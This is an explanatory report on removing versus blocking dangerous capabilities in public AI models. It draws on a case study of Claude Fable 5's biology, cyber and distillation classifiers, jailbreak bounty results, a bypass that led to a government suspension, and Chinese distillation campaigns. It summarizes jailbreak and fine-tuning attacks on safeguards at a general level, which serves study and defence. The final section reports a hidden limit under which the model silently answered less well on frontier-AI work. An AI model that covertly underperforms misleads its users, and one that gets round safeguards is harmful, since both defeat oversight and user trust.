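# Capability removal in public AI models as a barrier to misuse in biology, chemistry and model extraction

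## What it means to remove a capability from a public model

Capability removal means changing an AI model so that it cannot perform a particular type of task, such as answering expert questions about dangerous viruses. AI developers consider it for models they release to the public because people with harmful aims can use them too. The term is sometimes used loosely to include blocking, which stops users from reaching an ability the model still has. In both cases, a user who asks a forbidden question gets no useful answer. However, someone who gets around a block can use the ability behind it, while true removal leaves little or nothing to reach.

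Many dangerous abilities are dual use, meaning that they can also be used for good. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) note in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* that the knowledge required to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge required to develop biological weapons. A developer accepts some risk of misuse if it offers such an ability to everyone, but loses the benefits if it withholds the ability from everyone. This problem became a practical one in 2025, when several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts.

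### Where a model's knowledge sits

The language models behind chat products are neural networks, which consist of many simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, set by a number called its weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in response to the network's mistakes, so that later attempts are slightly better. Whatever a finished model has learned about chemistry or French grammar is stored in these weights, not in a list of facts that a developer could open and edit.

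Developers train a model in stages, starting with pretraining, in which they run billions or trillions of examples through the network. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge, which developers then adapt. Much of this adaptation is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data.

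The order of the training stages matters for removal. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that this knowledge is hard to remove afterwards. Fine-tuning can add knowledge too, but it is mainly an inexpensive way to change what a model does with what it already knows. A developer can use it to teach a finished model to decline certain requests, and a user can use it just as well to teach the model to stop declining.

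The public usually uses AI models as part of a larger system. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. A developer can therefore put a safeguard in the model itself, by changing its weights, or in the surrounding system, without changing the weights.

### Five measures and what each does to the model

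Blocking happens in the system around the model. A safety classifier, a separate and smaller AI system, checks the user's request or the model's answer and flags anything in a restricted area. The product then either gives no answer or uses a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. The best-known case is Claude Fable 5. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic describes it as the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards lifted for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

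Refusal training changes a model's weights by training it to decline certain requests. This makes the model less likely to answer them but doesn't remove the underlying knowledge. Kyle O'Brien, who researches alternatives to refusal training, writes that the unsafe knowledge "remains in the model's weights". Roland and colleagues group refusal training with classifiers and output filters because all three restrict what comes out and leave the capability intact.

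Testers can sometimes see directly that a safeguarded model still has a capability. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity evaluator SecureBio received several variants of an OpenAI model, all with the same checkpoint, or saved state. Some variants had the full public safeguards, others had the biology classifiers switched off, and one had neither classifiers nor refusals for biology. This last variant carried out high-risk biology tasks that every variant with the public safeguards refused.

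Removing the knowledge itself from a model requires defining a forget domain, the subject the model should be bad at, and a retain domain, everything it should still do well. Roland and colleagues measure performance on both with the loss, a standard score that is high when a model predicts a text badly. After a good removal, the loss is high on new text from the forget domain and low on new text from the retain domain.

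Unlearning is further training meant to erase chosen knowledge from a finished model. A developer can apply it late, without repeating pretraining. However, the forget domain and the retain domain share the same weights, so an adjustment aimed at one can damage the other. It is also hard to tell whether the knowledge is gone or only harder to reach. Roland and colleagues test this by fine-tuning the altered model on a small, fixed sample from the forget domain and then measuring again. If the model regains far more than the sample could have taught it, most of the knowledge was still in the model after unlearning.

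With data filtering, the developer leaves the material out of pretraining, so the model never learns it. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier picks out the harmful documents, and the developer trains a model from scratch on the rest. The developer has to decide to filter before pretraining, the most expensive stage of development. As Casper and colleagues point out, the developer may not discover a mistake in the filter until the end of a long training run. The developer may then have to start again.

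"Never learned" also has two limits. First, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering, found that its filtered models could still use dangerous information when a search tool or the prompt supplied it. Second, models sometimes infer general knowledge from scattered pieces in their training data, and Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether an unsafe capability could emerge from documents that a filter had rightly passed as harmless.

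Knowledge localization is meant to achieve the effect of filtering without a separate training run for each version of a model. The developer trains the model on the sensitive material but directs what it learns there into a part that can later be switched off. In the design by Roland and colleagues, the network has a large shared core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. Texts on virology always update the virology module but update the core only some of the time. Switching off the module should leave a model close to one that was never trained on those texts. A company could then offer the model with the virology module to a verified laboratory and the model without it to the public.

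### What a user can reach

The value of these measures depends on what the user can do with the model. Developers offer many levels of access, from a chat window to a full download, but three are enough to show how the safeguards differ.

Most people have prompt access, which means they send text to a company's service and receive text back. Every request passes through the company's safeguards, and the company can watch for misuse, close accounts and repair faults. The main threat is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguards. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. In a post about its own filtering research, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, the open-model research group EleutherAI argues that suppressing knowledge is a plausible defense only at this level, where users reach the model solely through interfaces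 that the developer monitors.

Some companies also sell fine-tuning access. The customer supplies training examples, and the company trains and hosts an adapted copy of the model. The weights stay with the company, but the customer's examples change them. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a case in which researchers undid a closed model's safety training through such a service. The company can still respond by inspecting the examples and keeping its classifiers running around the adapted copy.

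Weight access means that the user has a copy of the model itself. Open-weight models give everyone this access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines them as models whose parameters anyone can download from the internet, then use and modify without restriction. A thief who stole a closed model's weights would have the same access. Supplying a classifier with the weights does not prevent misuse, because the user can leave it out. The developer cannot monitor how the model is used or recall copies if it discovers a fault.

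| Measure | Prompt access | Fine-tuning access | Weight access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier, with or without a fallback | Holds until a user finds a jailbreak | Stays in place, because the company runs it | Gone as soon as the user leaves it out |
| Refusal training | Holds until a user finds a jailbreak | Further training can undo it | Further training can undo it, cheaply and unseen |
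| Unlearning | Holds if no form of question still reaches the knowledge | Further training may bring the knowledge back | Further training may bring the knowledge back, unseen |
| Data filtering | Holds, unless the user supplies the missing material | The user has to teach the model the subject | The user has to teach the model the subject, with no limit but cost |
| Knowledge localization | Like filtering, while the company keeps the part switched off | Like filtering, on the same condition | Like filtering, but only if the developer deletes the part before release |

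The table describes what should happen in principle, and no entry in its last column is a permanent barrier. Casper and colleagues state that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, and that developers can only hope to make doing so sufficiently burdensome. The useful measure for open-weight models is therefore how much data, computing or money someone needs to restore a removed capability. A price of a few hundred dollars would deter almost nobody with a serious purpose. If restoring the capability took nearly as much as training a new model, the release would have given an attacker very little.

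### Why model extraction is a different kind of problem

Biology and chemistry are bodies of knowledge and skill. A model can contain more or less information about how a pathogen behaves, and be better or worse at working out why an experiment failed. A developer can at least try to define the subject matter to remove (the forget domain), collect documents about it, and measure whether the model has become bad at it.

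Drawing the boundary is still difficult. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes SecureBio's test of refusals, which sorts biology prompts into three groups: a narrow set of the most dangerous topics, which SecureBio thinks developers should restrict; riskier research topics that verified researchers should be able to reach; and harmless or near-boundary biology that should be open to everyone. The middle group is hard to handle by removal. A classifier can answer a verified virologist and block the same prompt from an unverified user, but a model that never learned the material can't help either of them, so the developer would have to maintain a second version for verified researchers.

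Model extraction means copying a model by training on its outputs. Its main form is distillation without permission, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the answers of a stronger "teacher". The answers can be ordinary, such as a worked mathematics problem or a piece of code, but the developer objects to the purpose of the requests and often to their volume. Extraction therefore has no forget domain, whereas cyber, biology and chemistry each have a body of knowledge that a developer could in principle remove. Removing the ability that extraction exploits would make the model's answers, which are the product, worse for everybody, so the remaining option is to block the requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists certain distillation requests beside cyber, biology and chemistry requests among those that Fable 5 routes to a weaker model. The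 issue barely arises for open-weight models, since anyone can download a copy.

### What "reliably" means

A safeguard can work in one respect and fail in another. In *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, judged one safeguard by whether it was effective, selective and durable (able to withstand fine-tuning). It helps to divide the matter further, into four questions.

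A measure may not cover the whole domain, and testing may not reveal the gaps because developers usually test only a sample of the questions users could ask. The measure may work on one topic but not on a neighboring one, or block answers to questions but not help with a long task that uses tools. A classifier that stops every question on a test list may still miss the same subject in another form, and a filter for English text may pass the same facts in another language.

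Removal should be judged by whether it withstands efforts to recover the capability. Casual users give up quickly, so their failures prove little about what a determined user could do. A fair test needs strong elicitation, in which the tester tries to draw out the model's best performance. It also needs a stated budget, because "resistant" has no clear meaning without a figure for the effort resisted. Roland and colleagues describe their fine-tuning test as a model of a limited adversary, and they expect partial recovery, even from filtered models, when an attacker has substantially more data or computing.

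A safeguard can weaken over time even if nobody attacks the model. When a company hosts a model, the model or the system around it may change after launch. SecureBio has found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days, and it now repeats its refusal test regularly. The released weights of an open-weight model don't change, but the methods and data available for altering them keep improving.

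One test of a removal is whether it spares legitimate use. A developer could achieve excellent coverage by blocking or filtering out every mention of viruses, but the resulting model would be of little help to a nurse or a biology student. SecureBio therefore reports both the share of hazardous prompts that a model refuses and the share of benign prompts that it answers. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on hazardous prompts and zero on benign ones.

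## Claude Fable 5: biology and chemistry blocked in a deployed model

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a new language model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that defend critical software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, confirms that both forms have the same weights. They differ only in their safeguards, which makes Fable 5 a good case for studying what blocking can achieve.

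Earlier Claude models had classifiers for a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it was no longer certain that these were enough. Its models had become better at real scientific work, and it worried that well-resourced groups would seek help with dangerous research. It therefore restricted most requests about biology and chemistry, and accepted that this would block many harmless ones so that it could release the model quickly. Other new classifiers cover cybersecurity, distillation and the development of frontier AI models.

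### From a flagged request to a weaker model

The classifiers run alongside Fable 5 while it is in use. The biology classifier learns from a "constitution", a set of written rules that separate restricted content from permitted content, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). It checks users' requests for restricted biology tasks and the model's outputs for harmful material. When it detects either, the system stops Fable 5 from answering, sends the request to a weaker Claude model (Opus 4.8 at launch, Opus 5 by August) and notifies the user of the switch.

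The fallback is automatic on the website and in the apps. Developers who connect their own programs to the model instead get a block with a stated reason by default, and can choose to turn the fallback on. According to Anthropic, more than 95% of early sessions involved no fallback, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

None of these steps changes the model's weights. After a blocked virology question, the same network answers the user's next question about French grammar, and it still contains everything it learned about viruses. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic calls the successor models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, identical apart from their safeguards. AWS (2026) announced Mythos 5.1 as the same model "with its full cyber and bio capabilities retained", which could lead readers to conclude that Fable 5.1, the public version, had lost them.

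Theft is a particular concern because blocking leaves the ability in the weights. Anthropic acknowledges that a determined attempt by a highly sophisticated state could have "a significant chance" of reaching the unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights, though it did not believe such states were prioritizing this. Removing the ability would help protect against theft, which blocking cannot do.

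The fallback also depends on the weaker model being much less useful for harm. Axios reported at launch that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic's published scores suggest a smaller difference, at least for knowledge. On a test of virology questions with images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and Opus 4.8 scored 0.47, more than twice the human expert average of 0.221. Anthropic's older classifiers for weapons-related questions run on all its recent frontier models, so an openly dangerous request should meet another barrier after the switch. But a user whose question gets past those classifiers loses only the difference in ability between two strong models.

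### The ability behind the block

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

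The strongest sign of CB-2 ability came from a planning exercise on a harmless subject, protecting a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in language models and had 16 hours to produce a strategy with the help of Mythos 5. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The sample was small, and no team worked without the model, so the time saved is only an estimate.

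A chemistry trial did include a comparison group, with seven PhD chemists using the model and three others using only the internet. Those with the model did significantly better, and the overall benefit was mostly moderate. The participants also found serious weaknesses in the model, including arithmetic errors, inconsistent estimates and overoptimistic plans. Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in a laboratory before launch, so nobody knows whether they would have worked.

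The testers in these trials used versions of the model without the public safeguards. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so the results show which capabilities its classifiers must block. Anthropic wrote in August that Fable 5 itself could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning help the actor could not find elsewhere.

### Launch tests, all of them in cybersecurity

Anthropic published several tests of how well Fable 5's safeguards resist attack. The launch post summarizes them briefly and includes the most quoted result, that more than 1,000 hours of an external bug bounty, in which outsiders earn rewards for finding faults, produced no universal jailbreak. The system card gives the details.

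| Test | What the testers attacked | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's | About 100,000 attempts, on the order of 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two jailbreaks that each worked on one task |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 with its launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable way to complete them |
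| Unnamed outside partner | Fable 5 with its launch safeguards | Single requests, with and without 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful compliance |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns for each short task, with restarts after a block | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |

According to the system card, the roughly 1,000 hours of effort went into the public contest, where participants attacked Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. Both models used the same classifier, but an additional detector that reads the model's internal activity had to be trained separately for each. Anthropic also advises caution because participants could not automate their attacks through the programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, although a determined attacker might do both. The private contest did use Fable 5, but it was short and its identity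 checks reduced the number of attempts.

The partner found that Fable 5 complied with no harmful single requests, while the institute's testers obtained answers to such requests within hours. The results probably differ because the partner used jailbreaks that were already public, whereas the institute developed its own. A developer can train its classifiers against known methods, so a perfect score on those methods is weak evidence that the classifiers will block new ones. The institute described its findings as interim. It also warned that the time it had needed did not show how robust Fable 5 was compared with other models, because it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

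Other outside testers had mixed results, mostly against the protected version of Opus 4.8. Trajectory Labs got it to exploit a flaw in a web browser, but the approach took five days to adapt to the launch safeguards and did not provide general access to the model's hacking abilities. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours on a ransomware task and failed. The tests support Anthropic's claim that its cyber safeguards are extremely difficult, but not impossible, to break. They also fit its stated aim of making the remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough for the company to detect them before anyone uses them widely.

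All these figures concern cybersecurity. The system card's cyber chapter has a section on robustness testing, but its chapter on chemical and biological risk does not. Anthropic mentions a bug bounty among its protections against weapons-related misuse, but the chemical and biological chapter gives no hours, attempts or success rates. Anthropic left a comprehensive review of these safeguards to a later risk report. The card includes a broad test of harmful requests in 16 policy areas, in which Fable 5 responded harmlessly 96.94% of the time and Mythos 5, without the deployment safeguards, 97.09%. These are overall rates for ordinary requests, so they don't measure how well the biology classifier performs or resists attempts to evade it.

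The cyber results may not carry over to biology, because the biology classifier has different rules and different training data. Its very broad scope at launch probably made it harder to evade. It blocked innocent biology questions too, so disguising a dangerous question as one would not have helped. On the other hand, a cyberattack requires the model to carry out many steps, which gives the classifiers many chances to detect it. On one software-exploitation test they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. In biology, a few good answers might already be useful to someone with the skills to apply them, and in its cyber tests the institute obtained single answers fastest. Anthropic's own biological risk assessment focuses on help with long, multi-step projects, for which isolated answers matter less.

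### Suspension and return

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. The order barred access by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the government's letter gave no specific details of its security concern. Most of the public account therefore comes from Anthropic.

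The company believed that a report by Amazon researchers had prompted the order, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the government acted after learning of this report. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Nothing in Anthropic's account of the report concerns biology or chemistry.

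Anthropic replied that the bypass had given the researchers no special capability. It found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It argued that such a narrow jailbreak did not justify withdrawing a commercial model, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases of frontier models. It accepted, however, that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process.

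The comparison with weaker models is a good argument that this bypass did little harm, because an attacker gains little by tricking Fable 5 if a freely downloadable model can do the same work. It is a weaker argument about the safeguards themselves, because the classifiers failed to stop something they were supposed to stop. Anthropic's answer is that it deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and that the bypass let through only requests of this kind. The distinction is reasonable, but it depends on the company's judgment of which requests are dangerous. That is harder to judge in biology, where so much of the knowledge is dual use.

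A clean test record before launch also guarantees little. Quartz (2026) reported that, by Anthropic's count, the US government, the UK institute and other organizations had spent thousands of hours attacking the model before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The government knew of the narrower bypass within three days of the public release. An outside researcher made another claim in the same period. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, reported Anthropic's reply that some of the researcher's examples did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

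Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers only this method, and the classifier also flags harmless requests more often in routine programming. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. On June 26 the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and the public could use the model again from July 1.

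The episode shows an advantage of keeping a model on the company's own servers. Anthropic could withdraw the model at once, repair its safeguards in less than three weeks and give every user the repaired version.

### Later versions and access for verified biologists

Fable 5 has had two successors, and the basic arrangement has stayed the same. In August Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier to interrupt fewer everyday health and study questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biological research and drug development.

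Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 more capable than Mythos 5 in chemistry and biology but still below the next risk level, and it kept the restrictions on research biology. Researchers gave Mythos 5.1 open-source design tools and asked it to design proteins that bind to 12 chosen targets, a common first step in making a drug. Outside laboratories found that nearly half of its designs worked, compared with 10–15% typically in the field. Ordinary users of Fable 5.1, including legitimate scientists, could not get this help because requests about life-science research still went to Opus models.

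The announcement again describes attacks on the cyber safeguards. Two organizations did outside testing, and a third did automated testing. For chemistry and biology, the announcement reports tests of the model's capabilities but no attempts to break the classifiers. Anthropic also states that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. In the launch announcement, the same finding refers to the cyber safeguards.

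Anthropic serves biologists by giving verified users a less restricted version. At the June launch, it planned to offer a small number of researchers Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber safeguards. This plan became the Life Sciences Verification Program. By September, the company had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations. Participants get safeguards designed for professional research, and all other safeguards remain.

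Blocking makes such a program easy to run, because the company only has to change an account's rules and can reverse the change at any time. The barrier to misuse then depends partly on how well the company checks its users and how well those users protect their accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole organizations' access keys for AI services and used one key for about three weeks to attack others. None of those cases involved the biology program, but a key stolen from a verified laboratory could give the thief that laboratory's permissions.

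In November Anthropic released the current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the public model as the company's most capable for technical work, including the sciences. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted organizations in Anthropic's verification programs can use Mythos, the version for cybersecurity and life-science research.

### A test of what the public model knows about proteins

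Anthropic's statements are the main evidence that Fable's biological ability remains in the weights, but an outside test supports them. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, tested how well language models can continue the sequence of a protein that is unlikely to be discussed in their training data. A protein is a chain of amino acids, written as a string of letters, whose order determines what the protein does. Famous proteins are unsuitable for this test because their sequences may appear in many scientific papers in the training data.

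Tu therefore chose 668 proteins from bacteria and similar single-celled organisms called archaea. The proteins belonged to 167 families of unknown function, each the subject of at most three papers. The test cut each protein at five points, gave the model the part before the cut, and scored the amino acid it wrote next. Tu then repeated the test on shuffled copies, which contain the same amino acids in a random order. A model that used only amino acid frequencies would score equally well on both, so the difference between the scores measures how much the model has learned about real sequences.

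Fable 5.2 predicted the next amino acid correctly 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% of the time on shuffled ones, a difference of 45 percentage points. The difference was 32.5 points for ProGen3-3B, the best specialized open model in the comparison, which learned only from protein sequences. It was close to zero for models from OpenAI, Google and open-weight developers. The latest Claude models did better on larger protein families, as expected if they had learned from sequence databases. These models still succeeded on 56 proteins first made public in August 2026, so simple memorization is an unlikely explanation.

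Fable 5.2 must have produced most of these answers. The best Opus model in the test, Opus 5.5, was right only about 35% of the time on the real proteins, so a system that handed most of the questions to an Opus model could not have reached 54%. The public model therefore has an advanced biological skill, and ordinary access was enough to measure it.

Predicting parts of obscure bacterial proteins is far from making a weapon, and the classifiers may have been right to allow these questions. Tu's test also contained no viral proteins. A developer could in principle train a model on most of the world's protein sequences, excluding the dangerous ones, and it might still do well on the test. But the results rule out the idea that Anthropic keeps Fable 5.2 safe by giving it little biological knowledge in general.

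The difference between real and shuffled proteins was 7.7 points for Opus 4.8, the weaker model that Fable 5 fell back to at launch, and 9.6 points for Opus 5, which replaced it. For the newer Opus 5.5 it was 27.4 points, about the same as for the largest open protein model of its kind. If the weaker models keep improving, requests that fall back will reach models with greater biological ability, unless the developer also strengthens the safeguards on those models.

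Test scores from public models can hide this growth. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that some newer models score lower on biology tests than older models in the same family because their developers have added safeguards that block risky tasks. The models' underlying ability continues to rise, so a low score from a protected model is poor evidence that its developer has removed any capability.

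### What Anthropic has observed in use

Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 offers some evidence of how people behave once a model is public, which laboratory tests cannot show. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including biology. Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases it had found, so the report does not measure how common misuse is.

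The people involved used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic states that only one misuse case in the report, a case of illicit distillation, involved Fable or Mythos models. The biological cases therefore don't show anyone getting past Fable 5's safeguards. They do show that people have tried to misuse the wider Claude family in biology, and that family includes the Opus models that receive Fable's blocked requests.

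The absence of known biological misuse on Fable 5 is mildly encouraging, because it is consistent with the classifiers working well or discouraging people from trying. But Fable 5 was available for only about two of the nine months the report covers, because it launched in June and was then unavailable for almost three weeks. Some people may also have found the Opus models sufficient, and so had no reason to attack a more heavily guarded model.

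Anthropic can count only the misuse it notices. A successful jailbreak gets past the classifiers, and a careful user might spread a project over many innocent-looking questions or several accounts. If the company's later checks also missed such a case, it would not appear in the report. The number of detected cases can also rise because detection has improved, or fall because attackers have become more skilled. Without an independent estimate of how many attempts escape notice, nobody can calculate the safeguards' failure rate from these counts.

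Detection also depends on how much usage data the company can see. At launch, Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for all use of Fable 5, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. With Fable 5.1, it relaxed this rule for eligible business customers, who may use the model with no data retention until a new system is ready. Under that system, customers will store the data themselves and, by default, carry out any human review. Anthropic describes the new system as equally private and still highly effective against misuse. Until it is ready, the company has less data from these customers to search for attacks that its classifiers missed.

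## Model extraction: blocking a use when there is no knowledge to remove

A developer can copy a commercial model by distillation without access to its weights. The developer sends the model, called the teacher, a large set of prompts, saves the answers and fine-tunes a student model on the resulting pairs. After training, the student gives answers like the teacher's to similar prompts, including ones outside the original set. Much distillation is legitimate, and AI companies routinely use it to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

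Answers that show their working make especially good training material, because a student model can learn from the steps how to break problems down. It learns little about solving the next mathematics problem from a final answer alone. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026), a study of defenses against distillation, gives Stanford's Alpaca as an early example of copying from a commercial model. Alpaca is an open model trained on 52,000 instructions and answers that its makers obtained from GPT-3.5.

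Removing a subject from the teacher model does not prevent extraction, because the copier mostly wants the coding, reasoning and general competence that the company sells. Removal could still limit the harm a copy does, since a student model can't learn virology from a teacher that has no knowledge of it, although it may have learned some elsewhere. Blocking answers on the subject has a similar effect while the block holds. But a copy can still gain general skill from the teacher's harmless answers, and its developer may add no safeguards.

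### The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with the model. This broke Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China.

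| Company | Exchanges | What the requests targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by AI agents, tool use and coordination of tools |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek for about 1%. Overall, the accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which might not look unusual for a working programmer. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest that someone is collecting training data.

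Anthropic attributed the campaigns with high confidence, using internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers and matched details of the Moonshot requests to the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

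Outsiders can't check most of this, because the post describes the evidence without including the records. The number of exchanges shows the scale of the effort but not how much the three companies' models improved as a result, and the post gives no other measure of that improvement. Anthropic nevertheless claims that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models.

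Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, described a notably skeptical reaction to the claim. Critics accused Anthropic of a double standard because it had faced lawsuits over its own training data and had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over roughly 500,000 books. American companies often defend their own data collection as fair use while seeking action against foreign companies that train on their models' outputs. The article includes no response from the three companies.

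Anthropic also had a political interest in the story. In the same post, it argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for restricting China's access to advanced chips, since large-scale distillation needs them too. These objections justify caution about Anthropic's conclusions, but they don't contradict its figures. The use of thousands of fraudulent accounts is also harder to defend than distillation itself, which may be ordinary practice in the industry.

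Other companies made similar complaints that month. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) cites a Google threat report and a memorandum from OpenAI to a US House committee. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had disguised where its queries came from. The distillation case in Anthropic's September misuse report shows that attempts continued after February.

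### What a provider can do instead

A company that can't remove the useful ability can try to recognize the people copying it. Monitoring software looks for unusual volume, repetitive requests and accounts that act together. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect copying, including one for requests meant to draw out reasoning for use as training data. The company also shares technical signs of copying with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

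Identity checks are meant to keep copiers from getting accounts. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes people had most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. But copiers can replace banned accounts with new ones. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

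Providers can also make the answers less useful for training by rewording them, inserting errors or withholding part of them. As Libon and colleagues note, OpenAI gives users only summaries of the reasoning from its o-series models, and Anthropic has done the same with Claude 4. Many providers have also stopped revealing the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word, because they make the model easier to copy. Leaked source code from Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, showed that the company was adding descriptions of fake tools to some sessions. Libon and colleagues count this as a defense of the same kind.

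Finally, a provider can mark its answers with a faint statistical pattern and look for the same pattern in a suspect model. The mark is meant to provide evidence after copying has happened, not to prevent it, so it is useful only if the provider can test the suspect model and act on the result.

### Fable 5's distillation classifier

Fable 5 passes requests flagged as suspected distillation to Opus 4.8, as it does with flagged biology requests. Anthropic cited the February campaigns as background and warned that copies of Fable 5 could spread near-frontier abilities without appropriate safeguards.

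The fallback does not stop the copying, because the copier can still train on answers from Opus 4.8. It does withhold the newest model, which copiers seem to value, judging by how quickly MiniMax switched. But Opus 4.8 is a highly capable teacher, and each later fallback model will probably be better.

No public figure shows how well the classifier works. As with biology, Anthropic's launch post and system card report attempts to break the cyber safeguards but none to break this one. September's system card for Fable 5.1 has the same gap. The launch figure of more than 95% of sessions without a fallback covers all the classifiers together. It puts an upper limit on how often this one interrupts customers, but it doesn't measure how many copiers the classifier catches.

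Even a good test of single requests would miss much of the problem, because most requests in the February campaigns looked ordinary on their own. The exemption of some business customers from the 30-day data retention rule therefore matters at least as much for distillation as for biology.

### A limit that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with limits on its help with building frontier language models, including work on pretraining pipelines, large-scale training systems and AI chip design. Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. The company added the limits partly because it worried about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards, although it was uncertain how severe this risk was.

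Unlike the biology, cyber and distillation safeguards, this one was hidden from the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card, which explains that Fable 5 would continue to answer but less effectively. Anthropic could do this by changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity or applying a small adjustment to its weights. It estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The launch post went through the other safeguards one by one but did not mention this one.

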